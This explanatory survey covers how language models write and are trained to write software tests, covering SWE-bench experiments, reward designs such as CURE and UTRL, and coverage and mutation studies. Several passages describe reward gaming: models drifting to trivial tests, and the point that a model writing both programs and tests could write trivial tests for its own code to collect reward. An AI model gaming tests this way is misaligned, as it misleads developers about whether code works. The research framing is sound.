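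The table cannot show whether writing tests helps. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking differ in much more than their testing habits, and GPT-5.2 could simply be better at fixing bugs. Comparing one model's solved and unsolved issues is also unreliable, because a hard issue can lead to both more testing and more failure. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on unsolved issues and 4.82 times on solved ones, probably because they kept testing when they were stuck.

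Chen, Peng and colleagues therefore reran four of the models on the same 500 issues with changed prompts. They told two to write at least one new test file and the other two not to write any new test files or scripts. Because each model worked on the same issues both times, differences in model ability or issue difficulty can't explain a change in its results.

| Model | New instruction | Issues where test writing changed as asked | Solved, before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
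|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in issues solved is statistically significant. When GPT-5.2 wrote test files on nearly every issue, the cost increased but the total solved did not. It solved 27 issues that it had missed with the old prompt and missed 27 that it had solved. Each prompt was run only once, so it is impossible to tell whether the tests caused these changes or a second run with the old prompt would have produced similar ones.

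The evidence that Kimi and DeepSeek didn't need new tests is weaker. Both solved fewer issues without them, and the interval for Kimi includes losses of up to 32 of the 500. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed before. This hints that its tests were useful, but the original runs with test files had succeeded more often than those without (63% against 40%), and a rerun would probably have lost some of that advantage anyway.

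The comparison has other limits. Some of the original runs used a different release of mini-SWE-agent or a different route to the model, so Chen, Peng and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the prompt alone. All six models date from 2025, and newer models may test differently or benefit more from testing.

### Tests that reproduce a reported bug

Before fixing a reported bug, an agent can check that its test fails on the original code for the reason given in the issue, as *Issue2Test* does. The test may still require the wrong behaviour from the fixed code.

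*REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) makes such tests a required part of the repair. An agent first explores the code and expands the issue into a structured description, which includes steps to reproduce the bug and criteria for success. It writes a patch from this description, along with ten test scripts. Each script contains tests that reproduce the bug and tests that check whether older behaviour still works. The patch's score is the share of scripts it passes. If it fails any script, the agent looks for conflicts, omissions and ambiguities in the description, revises it, and tries again, for up to four rounds in the main experiments.

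Kuang and colleagues tested REAgent on 100 issues from each of three benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved 46% of the SWE-bench Verified sample, compared with 35% for Trae-agent, an industrial coding agent, using the same model. To measure what the tests contributed, they replaced the test runs with a language model that judged the description directly. This lowered the share of issues solved by 7.67 percentage points, averaged over two models and the three benchmarks.

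Most of the scripts were wrong. A script counted as correct only if its reproduction tests failed before the official fix and passed after it, and its other tests passed both before and after. The paper reports that an average of 23% of scripts were correct after one round and 46% after four, compared with 13% when a model wrote the tests directly. The paper's detailed results give slightly lower averages for REAgent, about 22% and 44%.

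Even so, imperfect tests can help in the search for a fix, because better patches only need to pass more of them than worse patches do. Suppose four of the ten scripts are correct, and a correct patch passes all four while a wrong patch passes one. If the other six scripts give both patches the same results, the correct patch still passes three more scripts. The wrong patch passes more overall only if it passes at least four faulty scripts that the correct patch fails, which could happen if those scripts and the wrong patch are based on the same misreading of the issue.

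TDFlow's results fit this explanation. When no patch passes every test, TDFlow submits the one that passes the most reproduction tests without breaking older ones. It still solved most issues where some of the generated tests were bad. Its success rate fell as the share of bad tests rose, and dropped sharply when none of the tests reproduced the bug.

Running a test can also reveal problems unrelated to its expected result, such as a crash or a patch that can't be applied to the code. This may explain part of REAgent's gain. When Kuang and colleagues removed the test runs, the share of patches that could be applied fell by 24.67 percentage points, much more than the share of issues solved did.

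These results don't contradict the finding that GPT-5.2 gained nothing overall from writing test files. REAgent uses its tests to decide whether to keep a patch or try again, and that experiment compared using tests with using a model's assessment. GPT-5.2 could already run existing tests and quick checks, and the new prompt only added test files.

Faulty tests are more dangerous when a system uses them to decide when to stop. REAgent accepts a patch immediately if it passes all ten test scripts. If the official fix would fail any of them, the accepted patch must behave differently from that fix.

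## How are models trained to write tests that tell right programs from wrong ones?

CodeT, TDFlow and REAgent use ordinary models to write tests, and many of those tests are wrong. Several groups have trained models specifically to write tests. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The difficulty is choosing the reward.

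### Why the obvious reward fails

An obvious choice is to reward a test if correct programs pass it. Take the earlier request to round a number with halves going up, for which only `floor(x + 0.5)` is correct:

| Test | `floor(x + 0.5)` | `round(x)` | `int(x)` | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 → 1 | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| 2.5 → 3 | pass | fail | fail | 1 |

Both tests earn the same reward, but the first does not distinguish between the three programs. It is also safer to write, because a model is less likely to get the expected result wrong for 1.2 than for 2.5. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards tests that check almost nothing.

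Rewarding tests only when programs fail them has the opposite problem, because a test that expects 7 for 1.2 fails every program, including the correct one. Tests that are both correct and able to expose a fault are also hard to write, since the inputs that expose subtle faults are often the ones whose correct results are hard to work out. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) trained models on tests with both properties. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this raised the share of such tests by 5.3 percentage points over prompting alone.

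### CURE's table of programs and tests

CURE, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trains one model to write both programs and tests. Each training problem comes with some known tests, and training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests from the problem description.
2. The system runs every program on every generated test and every known test, and records the results in a table.
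3. A program counts as correct if it passes all the known tests, and as wrong otherwise.
4. Each program earns one point for every known test it passes.
5. Each generated test earns a reward that depends on which programs pass it.
6. The system updates the model using both sets of rewards.

The reward for a generated test is:

```
reward = A * W - P
```

Here `W` is the number of wrong programs and `P` is the number of wrong programs that pass the test. `A` is 1 if every correct program passes the test and 0 if any of them fails it. (The paper's printed formula would make `A` zero whenever any program is wrong, but its explanation makes the intended meaning clear.)

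With the three rounding programs, the test that expects 3 for 2.5 earns 1 × 2 − 0 = 2. The test that expects 1 for 1.2 earns 1 × 2 − 2 = 0. A wrong test that expects 4 for 4.5 earns 0 × 2 − 2 = −2, because the correct program fails it and both wrong ones pass. If all 16 programs are correct, every test earns zero, so the model learns about testing only from problems it sometimes gets wrong.

### Where the reward comes from

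The formula comes from analyzing a simple selector that picks the program passing the most generated tests. Suppose the selector compares a correct program with a wrong one, and the correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong test. Let p be the probability that a generated test is correct, a the probability that the wrong program passes a correct test, and b the probability that it passes a wrong test.

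A test puts the correct program one point ahead if the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p(1 − a). It puts the correct program one point behind if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − p)b. In all other cases the two programs tie. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore:

```
μ = p(1 - a) - (1 - p)b
```

If μ is positive, the selector picks the correct program with probability at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), where m is the number of tests, so more tests make the choice more reliable. If μ is negative, more tests make the wrong choice almost certain.

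CURE estimates μ separately for each test. It replaces p with `A` and both a and b with `P/W`, the share of wrong programs that pass the test. The result simplifies to (`A*W` − `P`)/`W`. Since `W` is the same for every test of a given problem, CURE drops the division.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B for 100 steps with this reward and, separately, with the obvious one. The obvious reward produced weaker tests, but they were still quite useful. With the obvious reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong tests. With CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%. If half of the tests were correct in both cases, μ would be about 0.22 with the obvious reward and 0.27 with CURE's, and the model trained with the obvious reward would need about 1.6 times as many tests for the same guarantee.

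The guaranteed probability of a correct choice can be far below the actual one. For μ = 0.27 and 16 tests, the guarantee is only 14%, while the actual probability under the same assumptions is about 97%. It matters more whether the tests are independent and μ is positive, as the guarantee assumes. In the earlier table of five rounding tests, three were correct, and `round` passed two of those three and both wrong ones. That gives μ = 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, so more tests like these would make the incorrect `round` more likely to be chosen.

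### What CURE improved

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and one Qwen3 model, which reasons at length before it answers, on 4,500 problems from CodeContests. They then used five sets of programming problems to measure the accuracy of the tests, the accuracy of a single program, and the accuracy of choosing among 16 programs with 16 tests. Averaging over the five sets gives:

| Base model | Correct tests, before and after | One program | Best of 16 |
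|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3%, 60.0% | 30.2%, 34.5% | 36.5%, 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2%, 82.9% | 35.8%, 42.1% | 45.2%, 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4%, 78.5% | 63.4%, 64.9% | 69.0%, 70.8% |

Training improved the accuracy of the tests far more than the choice of programs. For Qwen3-4B, test accuracy rose by 26 points, but selection improved by less than two. The best-of-16 scores also depend on the programs, which improved along with the tests. A separate experiment isolates the effect of the tests by using the trained 4B model to test programs from other models. Compared with letting those models write their own tests, this raised the best-of-16 score by an average of 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

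CURE does not need a *reference program*, a solution that the researchers already trust, but it still needs known tests to determine which programs count as correct. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *LLM-Based Test Generation*, that training without reference code can therefore still involve reference supervision.

Gaps in the known tests can also distort the rewards. Suppose the known tests for the rounding problem use only the inputs 1.2 and 1.8. Both `floor(x + 0.5)` and `round` pass them and count as correct. A generated test that expects 3 for 2.5 catches the fault in `round` that the known tests missed, but its reward falls from 2 to 0 because `round` counts as correct.

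### Learning from a reference program

Researchers can check a test's expected result directly if they have a reference program they trust. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one to filter training examples for CodeRM in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*. Llama-3.1-70B writes tests for existing programming problems and repairs those that the reference program fails. A less capable model then writes wrong programs, and the researchers discard tests that don't reject them. They then train the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining tests.

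The resulting model, CodeRM-8B, did about as well as the 70B model that wrote its training examples. On HumanEval+, a random choice among Llama3-8B's programs was correct 53.6% of the time. CodeT raised this to 65.3% using tests from the 70B model. Choosing the program that passed the most tests raised it to 72.0%, whether CodeRM-8B or the 70B model wrote the tests. On LiveCodeBench, CodeRM-8B raised the result only from 12.0% to 15.2%.

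Ma and colleagues also had ordinary models write up to 100 tests per problem to study how the number of tests affects program selection. Each test contained several inputs, and a program had to get all of them right to pass. More tests consistently led to better program choices. With one test per problem, Gemma-2-27B was a much worse tester than Llama-3.1-70B, but with 100 tests it was about as good.

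Ma and colleagues sorted problems by how often the model solved them, leaving out those for which no program was correct, and found that the benefit was greatest on the harder ones. On easy problems most programs are already correct, so better selection makes little difference. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to predict each problem's difficulty and used more computation on the harder problems. This improved results on MBPP+ by at most about half a percent for the same total computation.

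CodeRM-8B also reads a candidate program when it writes a test, so it may copy the test's expected results from a faulty program.

### Training two models against each other

CodeRM learns from a fixed collection of wrong programs. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) presents UTRL, which keeps producing new wrong programs by alternately training one model to write tests and another to write programs. Both models start as Qwen3-4B, and each of the 15,249 training problems has a reference program.

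The test writer produces a suite of tests, and UTRL removes those that the reference program fails. The *discrimination reward* is the share of the other model's programs that fail at least one remaining test. For example, if three of five tests remain and four of six programs fail at least one of them, the reward is 4/6, or 0.67.

UTRL's second reward encourages valid tests. It is the number of valid tests divided by the suite's size or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. The minimum prevents a suite with only one trivial test from earning full marks. If the minimum were ten, that suite would earn 0.1 instead of 1. The test writer's total reward is a weighted average of the two rewards.

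The program writer then trains to pass as many of the valid tests as possible. After the first round of this training, the discrimination reward fell from 0.626 to 0.375, because the new programs were harder to find faults in. Training the test writer further raised it to 0.447. A third round brought no notable improvement.

To compare test writers, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 32 programs for each of 945 contest problems and chose the program that passed the most tests:

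| Source of the tests | Chosen program correct |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate known tests | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with UTRL | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-14B with UTRL | 15.0% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 20.3% |

UTRL trained a small model to write better tests than GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the strongest models. The small model's tests still missed many faults that the benchmark's tests caught. UTRL also improved the model that writes programs, which solved 15.3% of the problems with a single program, close to the 15.9% it reached when it trained on the benchmark's tests.

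In a comparison using Qwen2.5-7B and the same 4,500 problems, programs selected with UTRL's tests were correct 14.1% of the time, against 9.7% with CURE's. This doesn't show that reference programs are a better source of truth than known tests, because UTRL also trains its model to write a whole suite rather than one test at a time, as CURE does.

Later work keeps this contest but changes the opponents. *ATGen* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter test writer against faulty programs from GPT-4o-mini. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) let the test writer read the program it is trying to break. They argue that if one model wrote both the programs and the tests, this access would let it write trivial tests for its own programs and collect the reward for passing them. They therefore use two models with opposing rewards and check every test against a reference program.

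One example is a program that should list all the distinct triples in a list that add up to a target. The program sometimes returned the same triple twice, but it passed the human-written tests. After training, the test writer wrote a test with the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and a target of 0, which exposes the fault.

Letting the test writer read the program seems to help. In the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the program writer scored 72.7% on HumanEval+ when the test writer could read its programs and 68.7% when it could not. When the researchers rewarded the test writer only for valid tests, it drifted towards trivial ones, as one would expect from the rounding example.

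The case for using two models is weaker. At 7 billion parameters, Code-A1's program writer averaged 70.7% on three benchmarks, while a single model in both roles and a model trained on human-written tests each averaged 70.4%. On accuracy multiplied by mutation score, Code-A1's test writer scored 19.7 and the single model scored 19.5. The single model could not read its own programs, so the comparison doesn't test whether it would have cheated if it could. A newer method, *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), also aims for tests that a reference program passes and plausible wrong programs fail.

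### What happens without an outside source of truth

All of these methods get some information about correctness from outside the models in training:

| Method | Source of truth | Source of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRM | Reference program | A less capable model |
| UTRL | Reference program | The program writer in training |
| *ATGen* | Reference program, plus human-written tests to confirm faults | GPT-4o-mini |
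| Code-A1 | Reference program | The program writer in training |
| CURE | Known tests | The same model that writes the tests |

A reference program can give the expected result for any input, but it may have bugs or behave in ways the request didn't require. Known tests allow for different correct programs, but they cover only the inputs someone thought to test.

Another possible source is the code already in a project. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, without running any code, whether a new test will run successfully and whether it will improve coverage and mutation score. The model could provide rewards with little computation, but its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives, was only 0.69 out of 1. Because its training labels come from running tests on existing code, a test that correctly fails on a faulty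 program would probably count as a bad test.

Without an outside source, the result depends on what the two models are rewarded for. If both are rewarded when programs pass tests, they can end up with trivial tests or make the same mistake. If the test writer is rewarded when programs fail, it can earn rewards by writing tests that no program can pass. Using agreement among programs to decide which ones are correct seems to avoid both problems, but programs that share a mistake can then be judged correct, as they can with CodeT.

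Suppose CURE had no known tests and treated the largest group among the earlier ten rounding programs (six with `round`, three with `floor(x + 0.5)`, one with `int`) as correct:

| Test | Reward with the true labels | Reward if `round` counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 → 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 → 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 → 3 | 7 | −3 |
| 0.5 → 0 | −7 | 3 |
| 4.5 → 4 | −7 | 3 |

The model would now get its highest rewards for the two wrong tests and its lowest for the only test that exposes the fault. If the same labels were also used to reward the programs, the model would write `round` more often, and the majority would grow.

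Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest training CURE without labelled data as future work. They base this on an experiment in which tests from their trained 4B model worked about as well as known tests for training Qwen2.5-14B to write programs. But the 4B model was itself trained on known tests. In the rounding example, one known test, that 2.5 should give 3, would be enough to correct the rewards, because `round` would fail it and count as wrong.

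## How good are model-written tests by coverage and mutation scores?

CURE and UTRL grade a test by whether it separates correct programs from wrong ones. Someone who receives a single program with its tests has no set of correct and wrong programs to run them on, but can still measure the tests' coverage and mutation score.

### A worked example

```
line coverage   = lines the tests run / all executable lines
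branch coverage = branches the tests take / all branches
mutation score  = mutants killed / (all mutants - equivalent mutants)
```

A *branch* is one of the ways a program can go at a decision, such as the true or the false side of an `if`. A *mutant* is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault. The tests *kill* a mutant if they pass on the original and at least one of them fails on the copy.

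Suppose a library charges 2 euros for each day a book is late, for at most ten days:

```
def late_fee(days):
    if days > 10:
        days = 10
    return days * 2
```

A model delivers it with this test:

```
def test_late_fee():
    late_fee(3)
    late_fee(15)
```

The two calls run every line of the function and take both branches, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. But the test has no assertion, so it can fail only if the function crashes or never finishes. The table shows what happens to five mutants as the test gains one assertion after another:

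| Mutant | No assertions | Add 3 → 6 | Add 15 → 20 | Add 11 → 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `days <= 10` for `days > 10` | survives | killed | killed | killed |
| `days + 2` for `days * 2` | survives | killed | killed | killed |
| `days = 11` for `days = 10` | survives | survives | killed | killed |
| `days > 11` for `days > 10` | survives | survives | survives | killed |
| `days >= 10` for `days > 10` | survives | survives | survives | survives |
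| Mutation score | 0/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

Coverage is 100% in every column. The first two assertions only check results that the original test computed and ignored. The third needs a new input, 11, because that is the only whole number of days for which the fourth mutant gives a different fee.

No test can kill the last mutant, because it differs from the original only when `days` is exactly 10, and then it replaces 10 with 10. The formula leaves out such an *equivalent mutant*, whose code is different but whose behaviour is the same. Counting it would lower the score of the best possible suite to 4/5. No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, and some studies divide by all mutants, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

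Real suites can check almost as little as the first version of this test. The paper on MutGen, a test generator, describes a suite with 100% coverage and a mutation score of 4%.

### Functions from real projects

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (August 2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues released a set of 3,909 Python functions from public code. They kept only functions with many possible paths and dropped any whose tests they found in the same public collection, since a model may have memorised those tests in training. Each model read a function and wrote five tests for it, one at a time, and was told to make each new test different from the earlier ones.

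On the real functions, tests from 12 models averaged 45.1% line coverage and 30.2% branch coverage. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest branch coverage, at 39.3%. On TestEval, an older benchmark of 210 programming puzzles, the same 12 models averaged 92.2% line coverage and 82.0% branch coverage.

Few of the tests were correct. The paper's abstract gives an average of 41.3%, but its detailed results give 12.6%. The coverage figures must include incorrect tests. When each model had written only one test per function, 12.7% of the tests were correct, so the correct ones alone could have averaged at most 12.7% line coverage, but the reported figure was 36.2%. A test with a wrong expected result still runs the code, as with InCoder's tests on HumanEval.

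The average mutation score was 40.2%, but this figure is less trustworthy. Under the paper's definition, a test can kill a mutant only if it passes on the original function, so the score for one test per function should also have stayed below 12.7%. But the paper reports 20.3%. It may have averaged over fewer functions. It also lists identical TestEval mutation scores for three models, which looks like a copying error.

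Huang and colleagues also ran the same models on a larger set that adds functions whose tests were public. On that set, 44.5% of the tests were correct and branch coverage was 40.1%. They attribute the difference to memorised tests. Memorisation probably explains part of it, but functions that people chose to test may also be easier to test.

All 12 models were open and had at most 33 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Among them, the models that were better at writing code also wrote more correct tests for the real functions, which suggests that newer models would do better.

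### Maintaining a project's tests

Agents often work in projects that already have tests, which they must extend or repair. *TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,539 such tasks from 192 projects in Python, Java and Go. In some tasks the test file is empty or incomplete. In others the researchers broke it, for instance by deleting an import or the assertions, or replaced it with an older version that no longer matches the code. The model receives the code file and the test file and rewrites the tests. If its answer fails, it sees the error message and may try again, up to three attempts in total.

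| Model | Pass rate | Gain in line coverage, in points | Gain in mutation score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.4% | 20.8 | 11.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32.8% | 16.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 18.6% | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Devstral-Small | 11.0% | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.3% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.9% | 4.8 | 2.6 |

GPT-5's gains came mostly from Go, where it added 38.8 points of coverage and 28.1 points of mutation score. In Java it added 8.1 and 1.9, and in Python 9.2 and 0.5. The Python test files started with higher scores, which left less room for improvement. That can't explain the small gain in Java's mutation score, which started lower than Go's.

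For most of the models, over 60% of the failures were errors that appeared only when the tests ran. GPT-5's pass rate was 30.7% on the first attempt and rose when it was given error messages. The models were given only the two files, so an agent that can search the project and run the tests without limit might do considerably better.

### Claude's tests against human tests

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) studies tests that a model wrote together with its code during ordinary work. Over several weeks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 built Extractor, a tool that recovers data formats from compiled Apple software. Claude wrote all of the code and all 1,423 tests. In 78% of the episodes in which it wrote or changed tests, nobody had asked for any. In the rest, the requests were as general as "add extra tests if needed". Leith never published the code, so Claude could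 not have seen it in training.

For comparison, Leith used the mostly human-written tests of two large Python projects, Django and the data-analysis library pandas. He drew random tests that had entered each project together with a change to its code, and put them all through the same four checks:

1. Undo the code change that came with the test, and see whether the test now fails.
2. Put small faults into the lines that the change touched, and count how many the test catches.
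3. Put small faults into all the code that the test appears to run, leaving out shared scaffolding, and count again.
4. Have AI agents judge the test's design on seven points, such as whether the assertion checks what the test's description claims. A person verified every defect that the agents rated critical.

| Result | Extractor (Claude) | Django | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
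| Faults caught in the changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Faults caught in all the code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design defect | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests with a moderate design defect | 19.4% | 12.9% | 14.8% |

The mutation scores are low partly because each is for a single test, which usually checks only some of the code it runs. Whole test suites scored 58.8% for Extractor and 58.3% for a similarly sized part of Django.

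Leith then calculated how much worse Claude's tests could be, given the sampling error. At 95% confidence, they score at most 3.3 points lower than Django's on the first check, 0.5 lower on the second and 5.9 lower on the third, and their rate of critical defects is at most 2.3 points higher. Compared with pandas's tests, they score at most 1.4 points lower on the first check, at least 2.4 higher on the second and at most 2 lower on the third, and their rate of critical defects is at most 3.2 points higher. He concludes that recent Claude models write tests no weaker than the human-written ones.

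The three checks that break the code support this well, but the design check supports it less. If moderate defects count too, about 21% of Claude's tests had a flaw, compared with 14% for Django and 15% for pandas, and these differences are probably not due to chance.

One of Claude's critical defects concerns a function that finds a program image by name. The function should try an exact match first, then a partial one. Claude's test was meant to show that the exact match takes priority, but it set up only one image, which either match would find. When Leith disabled the exact match, the test still passed. Adding a second image whose name contained the first one's would have exposed the fault.

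Humans make similar mistakes. A Django test was meant to check for both an error and a deprecation warning, but because of the order in which Python closes nested checks, the error disabled the warning check. The test would still pass if Django stopped giving the warning.

The study used the same method on three different projects. Some code is easier to test, so any difference, or the lack of one, may come partly from the projects rather than from who wrote the tests. Extractor is also Leith's own tool. The study covers only one language and one family of models, and Leith suspects that Claude is especially well trained in Python.

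The first check is also lenient. When a change introduces a new function, undoing the change removes the function, so any test that calls it fails, however weak the test's assertion. The design check flagged seven Extractor tests for a weak assertion. All seven had real defects, but three of them passed the first check in this way.

To look beyond his own tool, Leith also scored Claude's tests in Quay and AWX, two large open-source projects that mix human and AI work. On the third check, the Quay tests caught 44.8% of the faults and the AWX tests caught 58.8%. Critical defects appeared in 3.7% of the Quay tests and 2.9% of the AWX tests. A Quay maintainer told Leith that Claude had worked largely on its own from a ticket number. The AWX developers didn't reply, so nobody outside the project knows how much people revised those tests.

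### Why earlier studies found worse tests

Leith's main explanation is that the models improved. In an earlier study he cites, only 24.8% of GPT-3.5's tests compiled and passed. His best evidence comes from Quay, where 24 of 233 tests (10.3%) by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical defects, compared with 8 of 214 (3.7%) by the 4.6 models. Because these tests come from one project, differences in the code being tested are less likely to explain the gap, but the team may also have changed its instructions or reviewed the later tests more carefully.

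In most earlier studies, a model received a finished function and wrote tests for it in isolation, whereas Claude wrote Extractor's code and tests together over weeks.

The studies also count different tests. Huang and colleagues count every test a model produces, including those that fail immediately. Leith counts only tests that were added to the project and pass on its code, so if an agent runs a broken test and repairs it before saving its work, the broken version isn't counted. A model could therefore do badly by Huang and colleagues' method and well by Leith's.

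Because of how Leith selected his sample, every test in it passes on the code it came with. His checks therefore measure whether the tests would catch faults introduced later, but can't show whether they would have exposed a fault that was there from the start.

### Do the scores predict the finding of real bugs?

Coverage alone can be a poor guide to how many bugs tests catch. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared tests on 29 historical bugs in Python projects. The model's tests caught 69% of the bugs with 84.8% line coverage, while general-purpose human tests caught 17.2% with 88.5% line coverage. As Leith notes, the model had the bug report and the fix, so the comparison doesn't show that it is a better tester. But it does show that tests with similar coverage can differ fourfold in the bugs they catch.

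Larger test suites run more code and catch more bugs simply because they contain more tests. In earlier research on human-written tests, Inozemtseva and colleagues (2014) and Papadakis and colleagues (2018) found that much of the apparent value of coverage and mutation scores disappeared when they compared suites of equal size.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated both studies in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, using tests from 11 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for 13 settings in total. The models wrote tests for 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs with a faulty and a fixed version of each program. In every setting, the model wrote one suite from the fixed version of each method and another from the faulty version, for a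 total of 101,123 tests. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one.

With suites written from the fixed code, the scores were good at ranking models. Across the 13 settings, branch coverage and the mutation score each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) The correlation was weaker for line coverage, at 0.62, and for a version of the mutation score that ignores mutants in code the tests never run, at 0.49. With so few settings, the 0.49 could be chance.

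Suite size made little difference to the correlation. When Zhao and colleagues cut every suite to five tests, it was still 0.86 for branch coverage and 0.70 for the mutation score. They think the older studies' results differ because those researchers drew tests at random from a whole project, so each extra test almost automatically added coverage. A model's suite covers one method, and its size depends largely on how much there is to test.

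The correlation of 0.86 is based on only thirteen points, so its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.96. General ability may also explain much of the correlation, since a stronger model is likely to reach more branches and write better assertions.

Zhao and colleagues found that, within a single model, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was typically below 0.2, and the correlation for mutation scores was also weak. This matters for a reviewer, who usually has one suite from one model and wants to know whether it is any good. The study doesn't quite answer that question, because each model wrote only one suite per version of a method. The correlations therefore compare suites for different methods, some with bugs that are much harder to find. Of two suites for the same method, the one with the higher score may still usually be better.

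### When the code is already wrong

All of these correlations come from tests that the models wrote from correct code, which matches the situation of a developer who wants to protect a working program. Code delivered with its own tests is new and may be wrong, so it is closer to the second half of the study, where the models wrote tests from the faulty version.

Coverage was no longer useful there, because its correlation with bug detection was weak both within models and across them. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for these suites, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the program. Tests that expose the existing bug fail on that program, so mutation testing would exclude them.

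One of the methods, `StringUtils.equals`, should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returns false when it compares the string "abc" with a `StringBuilder` containing the same text. A model wrote a test that expects true when it was given the fixed code, and a test that expects false when it was given the faulty code with the same prompt. The second test runs the faulty line, so it adds to coverage, but it passes on the faulty code and would fail on the fixed code. One of the main reasons wrong programs pass their own tests is that models copy faults from the code into the tests.

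In the late-fee example, suppose the library's limit is 14 days and the programmer wrote 10 by mistake. The fee for 15 days should then be 28 euros, but a tester who works from the code will expect 20. The finished suite from the table still has 100% line coverage, 100% branch coverage and a perfect mutation score. Both kinds of score measure the tests against the program as written, so neither can show that the limit is wrong.

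### Gaps that both scores miss

Even when the code is right, a suite with good scores can leave whole kinds of behaviour unchecked. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in tests written by GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini-3.6-flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. They took 895 complex Java functions and derived from each one's code a list of "obligations", or things a test should try or check. Each model then wrote tests for each function using four prompting methods, which gave 14,320 test files.

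Of these files, 72.1% compiled, ran and contained real tests. GPT-5.4 failed least often (13.4%) and Qwen3-Coder-30B most often (65.3%). Wrong expected results caused 15.6% of the failures, or about 4% of all files.

The usable tests often tried values that the code suggests. They tried true and false for over 93% of the parameters that accept them. But they tried empty text or an empty list in only 38.8% of the cases where that was possible, `null` (Java's marker for a missing value) in 34.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%.

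Two tests, one with an empty string and one with a non-empty string, achieve full branch coverage of the condition `obj == null || obj.isEmpty()`. If the tests check the results, they also kill the mutants that negate either half of the condition. But neither test uses `null`, so both would still pass if someone deleted the `null` check, even though the program would then crash on a `null` value.

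Error handling was the weakest area. Shi and colleagues emptied `catch` blocks, the code that runs after an error, and reran the tests. The tests detected the change in only 10% of cases. They detected the removal of a `default` case, which handles any value that the program doesn't list explicitly, in 31%. PIT, a widely used mutation tool, gave much higher figures for both (about 45%), but its scores cover only the code that it mutates. It produced mutants for fewer than half of these `catch` blocks and `default` cases, and for only 1.4% of statements that raise an error on purpose.

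The tests were much better at checking simple results than the contents of objects. Shi and colleagues found that the tests detected about 90% of changes to a returned true or false. When the researchers kept a returned object but reset the values inside it to defaults, the tests detected the change in 53 of 163 cases (about 33%), apparently because many tests check little more than that an object was returned.

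These gaps depend partly on the prompt. When GPT-5.4 planned its tests before writing them, it tried `null` in 66% of cases, up from 33%. Telling it which mutants had survived raised this to 69%. Tests for a second set of 700 simple functions also lacked negative and empty values, so complexity alone doesn't cause these gaps.

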